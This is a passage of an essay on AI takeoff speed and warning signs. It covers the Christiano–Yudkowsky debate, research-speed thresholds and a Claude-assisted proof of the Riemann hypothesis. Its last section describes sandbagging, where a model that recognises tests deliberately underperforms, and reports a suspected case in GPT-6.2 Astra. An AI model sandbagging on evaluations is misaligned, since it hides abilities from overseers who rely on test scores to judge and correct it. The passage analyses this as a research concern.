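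Christiano can accept that there is one key ingredient. He argues that people usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before the real thing, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world. In Byrnes's scenario, this suggests that the first AI with the new way of learning would work badly and need a huge data centre. Developers would probably combine it with language models to get something useful sooner.

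Evolution partly supports this reply, because the brain's way of learning arose in small steps and so probably contains parts that are useful on their own. But people who copy a design may not repeat the order in which it arose. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, whereas someone assembling a modern one from parts might see nothing move until the last part was in place.

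### What each side expects to see

Christiano makes a testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than twenty years. A jump like the one Byrnes describes could skip the four-year doubling, but anyone observing this would learn it too late for it to be useful.

The two views also differ about what comes earlier. If one ingredient is missing, a design that had seemed unimpressive should start doing well in many unrelated fields at about the same time, possibly at a small laboratory. Hanson's view implies that each field will need its own improvements. Christiano's implies a period when several competing companies sell products with a weak form of the new ability. Byrnes also predicts that language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars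 a year in revenue without human help, which could be proved wrong at any time.

In an exchange that began in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano gave odds on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since he had thought the result at least twice as likely as Christiano did. It suggests that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, but it gives little reason to think that a single ingredient was responsible.

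### Why a warning might come too late

AI could have a weak version of the missing ability for years without affecting the pace of research. In the laboratory from the first example, AI might also be able to do the last tenth of the work, but at only 1/64 of a person's pace, with its speed doubling every six months. People would keep doing that tenth themselves for three years, until AI caught up.

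| Time | AI's pace on the last tenth, compared with people | Pace of the whole laboratory, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1/64 | 9 times |
| 2 years | 1/4 | 9 times |
| 3 years | the same | 9 times |
| 3½ years | 2 times | 17 times |
| 4 years | 4 times | 29 times |
| 6 years | 64 times | 95 times |

The ability improves at a steady rate, but the laboratory's pace of research is flat for three years and then triples within a year. Designers would see the change coming three years ahead if they tested the ability directly, but would get no warning if they tracked only the speed of research. Christiano could fairly object that 64 slow copies might share the work and match one person from the start. The example assumes that the work cannot be divided this way, which may be true of judging where a whole project should go.

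Designers can test an ability directly only if they can name it. If they can't, they can still see that people now spend 100 of every 109 days on something that AI does badly. They can tell from this roughly where the gap is, but not whether AI will close it next month or in ten years.

Some of the companies' thresholds for self-improvement depend on research speed. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, includes a sustained fivefold speed-up. The laboratory in the table passed that speed before the period the table covers, so gaining the last ability would not take it past any new threshold.

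If the missing ability took up 30% of the original work instead of 10%, the laboratory's pace would level off at about 3.3 times the old one. It would stay below the threshold until the ability arrived, and the company would then need several more months to confirm that the new pace had lasted. In three months at 20 times the old pace, the laboratory would make as much progress as it used to make in five years. Outside measurement also takes time, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data.

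OpenAI also tests for particular research skills. Mowshowitz lists the five tests behind OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model must find out why an experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, shorten the training of a small model, improve a trained model, and build a model from competition data. Each test gives the model a stated problem and a way of scoring the answer, so a model could get full marks on all five and still be unable to tell which problems are worth working on.

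### Accepting a result without sharing the ability

People can recognise an ability they don't understand if they can check what it produces. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first suspected was a mistake. They came to admire it, and AlphaGo won the game. They could not have predicted the move, an example of Vingean uncertainty, but they could tell who had won from the rules of Go. Research has no such rules for deciding who is right, so people might ignore an equally strange suggestion.

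Mathematics has an even stricter check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

where s is a complex number. The sum works only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread along the number line.

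Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against a few basic axioms. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. If the proof is meant to settle the Riemann hypothesis, somebody also has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, because the software checks only that the code proves that statement.

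The proof has passed these checks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

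It is therefore reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved, though official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its million-dollar prize (Forshaw, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). Its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

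Checking of the proof has gone further than human understanding of it. Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes his warning that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depends on thirteen statements it does not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has fully reviewed either.

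None of this shows that a higher kind of intelligence produced the proof. People might have found it with more time, and they may well come to understand it. Root.cz reports that Rubinstein has already set out the basic argument in 15 steps. The cut from 17 million lines to 76,000 also suggests that most of the original length came from how Claude first wrote the proof, not from the difficulty of its ideas. The checkers can confirm that the result is true, but not whether Claude formed a new concept or did a very long search with familiar ones.

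#### How much warning the proof gave

The Riemann hypothesis is also a useful test of how well people can foresee an AI achievement they can name. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) says that in August Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a known result about how many of the zeros have a real part of 1/2. According to ETV Bharat, the company did not expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof.

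On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came about six weeks later. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and he called the full one "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

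Christiano's supporters can point out that a worse version did come first, and Yudkowsky's can reply that it didn't help the experts much. Both seem right, which suggests that an ability may develop gradually and still give little useful warning. In this case everybody knew the goal and could tell how close each partial result came to it. Designers waiting for an ability they cannot name would have less to judge their progress by.

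Yudkowsky regards the proof as the warning sign people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. That is plausible for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests. The proof is much weaker evidence about the parts without them, such as choosing a research direction that may take ten years to produce results. If those parts hold back the rest, AI could keep solving famous problems while the bottleneck remained.

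### Models that recognise tests

Even a good test of the missing ability could mislead designers, because a model that recognises the test can deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to the company's safety documentation, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

Imagine a model that can always do a task but fails on purpose whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it scores 50%. If a later version has the same ability but recognises 95% of them, it scores 5%. The designers would think the ability had almost disappeared.

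Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model deliberately underperformed, though the two sets of tests may have measured different things. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

The possibility that a model is deliberately hiding an ability still makes low scores harder to interpret. Designers already had to consider whether the model lacked the ability or the harness prevented the model from showing it, and this adds a third explanation. High scores on problems with strict checks, such as proving a theorem, are much less affected, because a model can't fake a valid proof.
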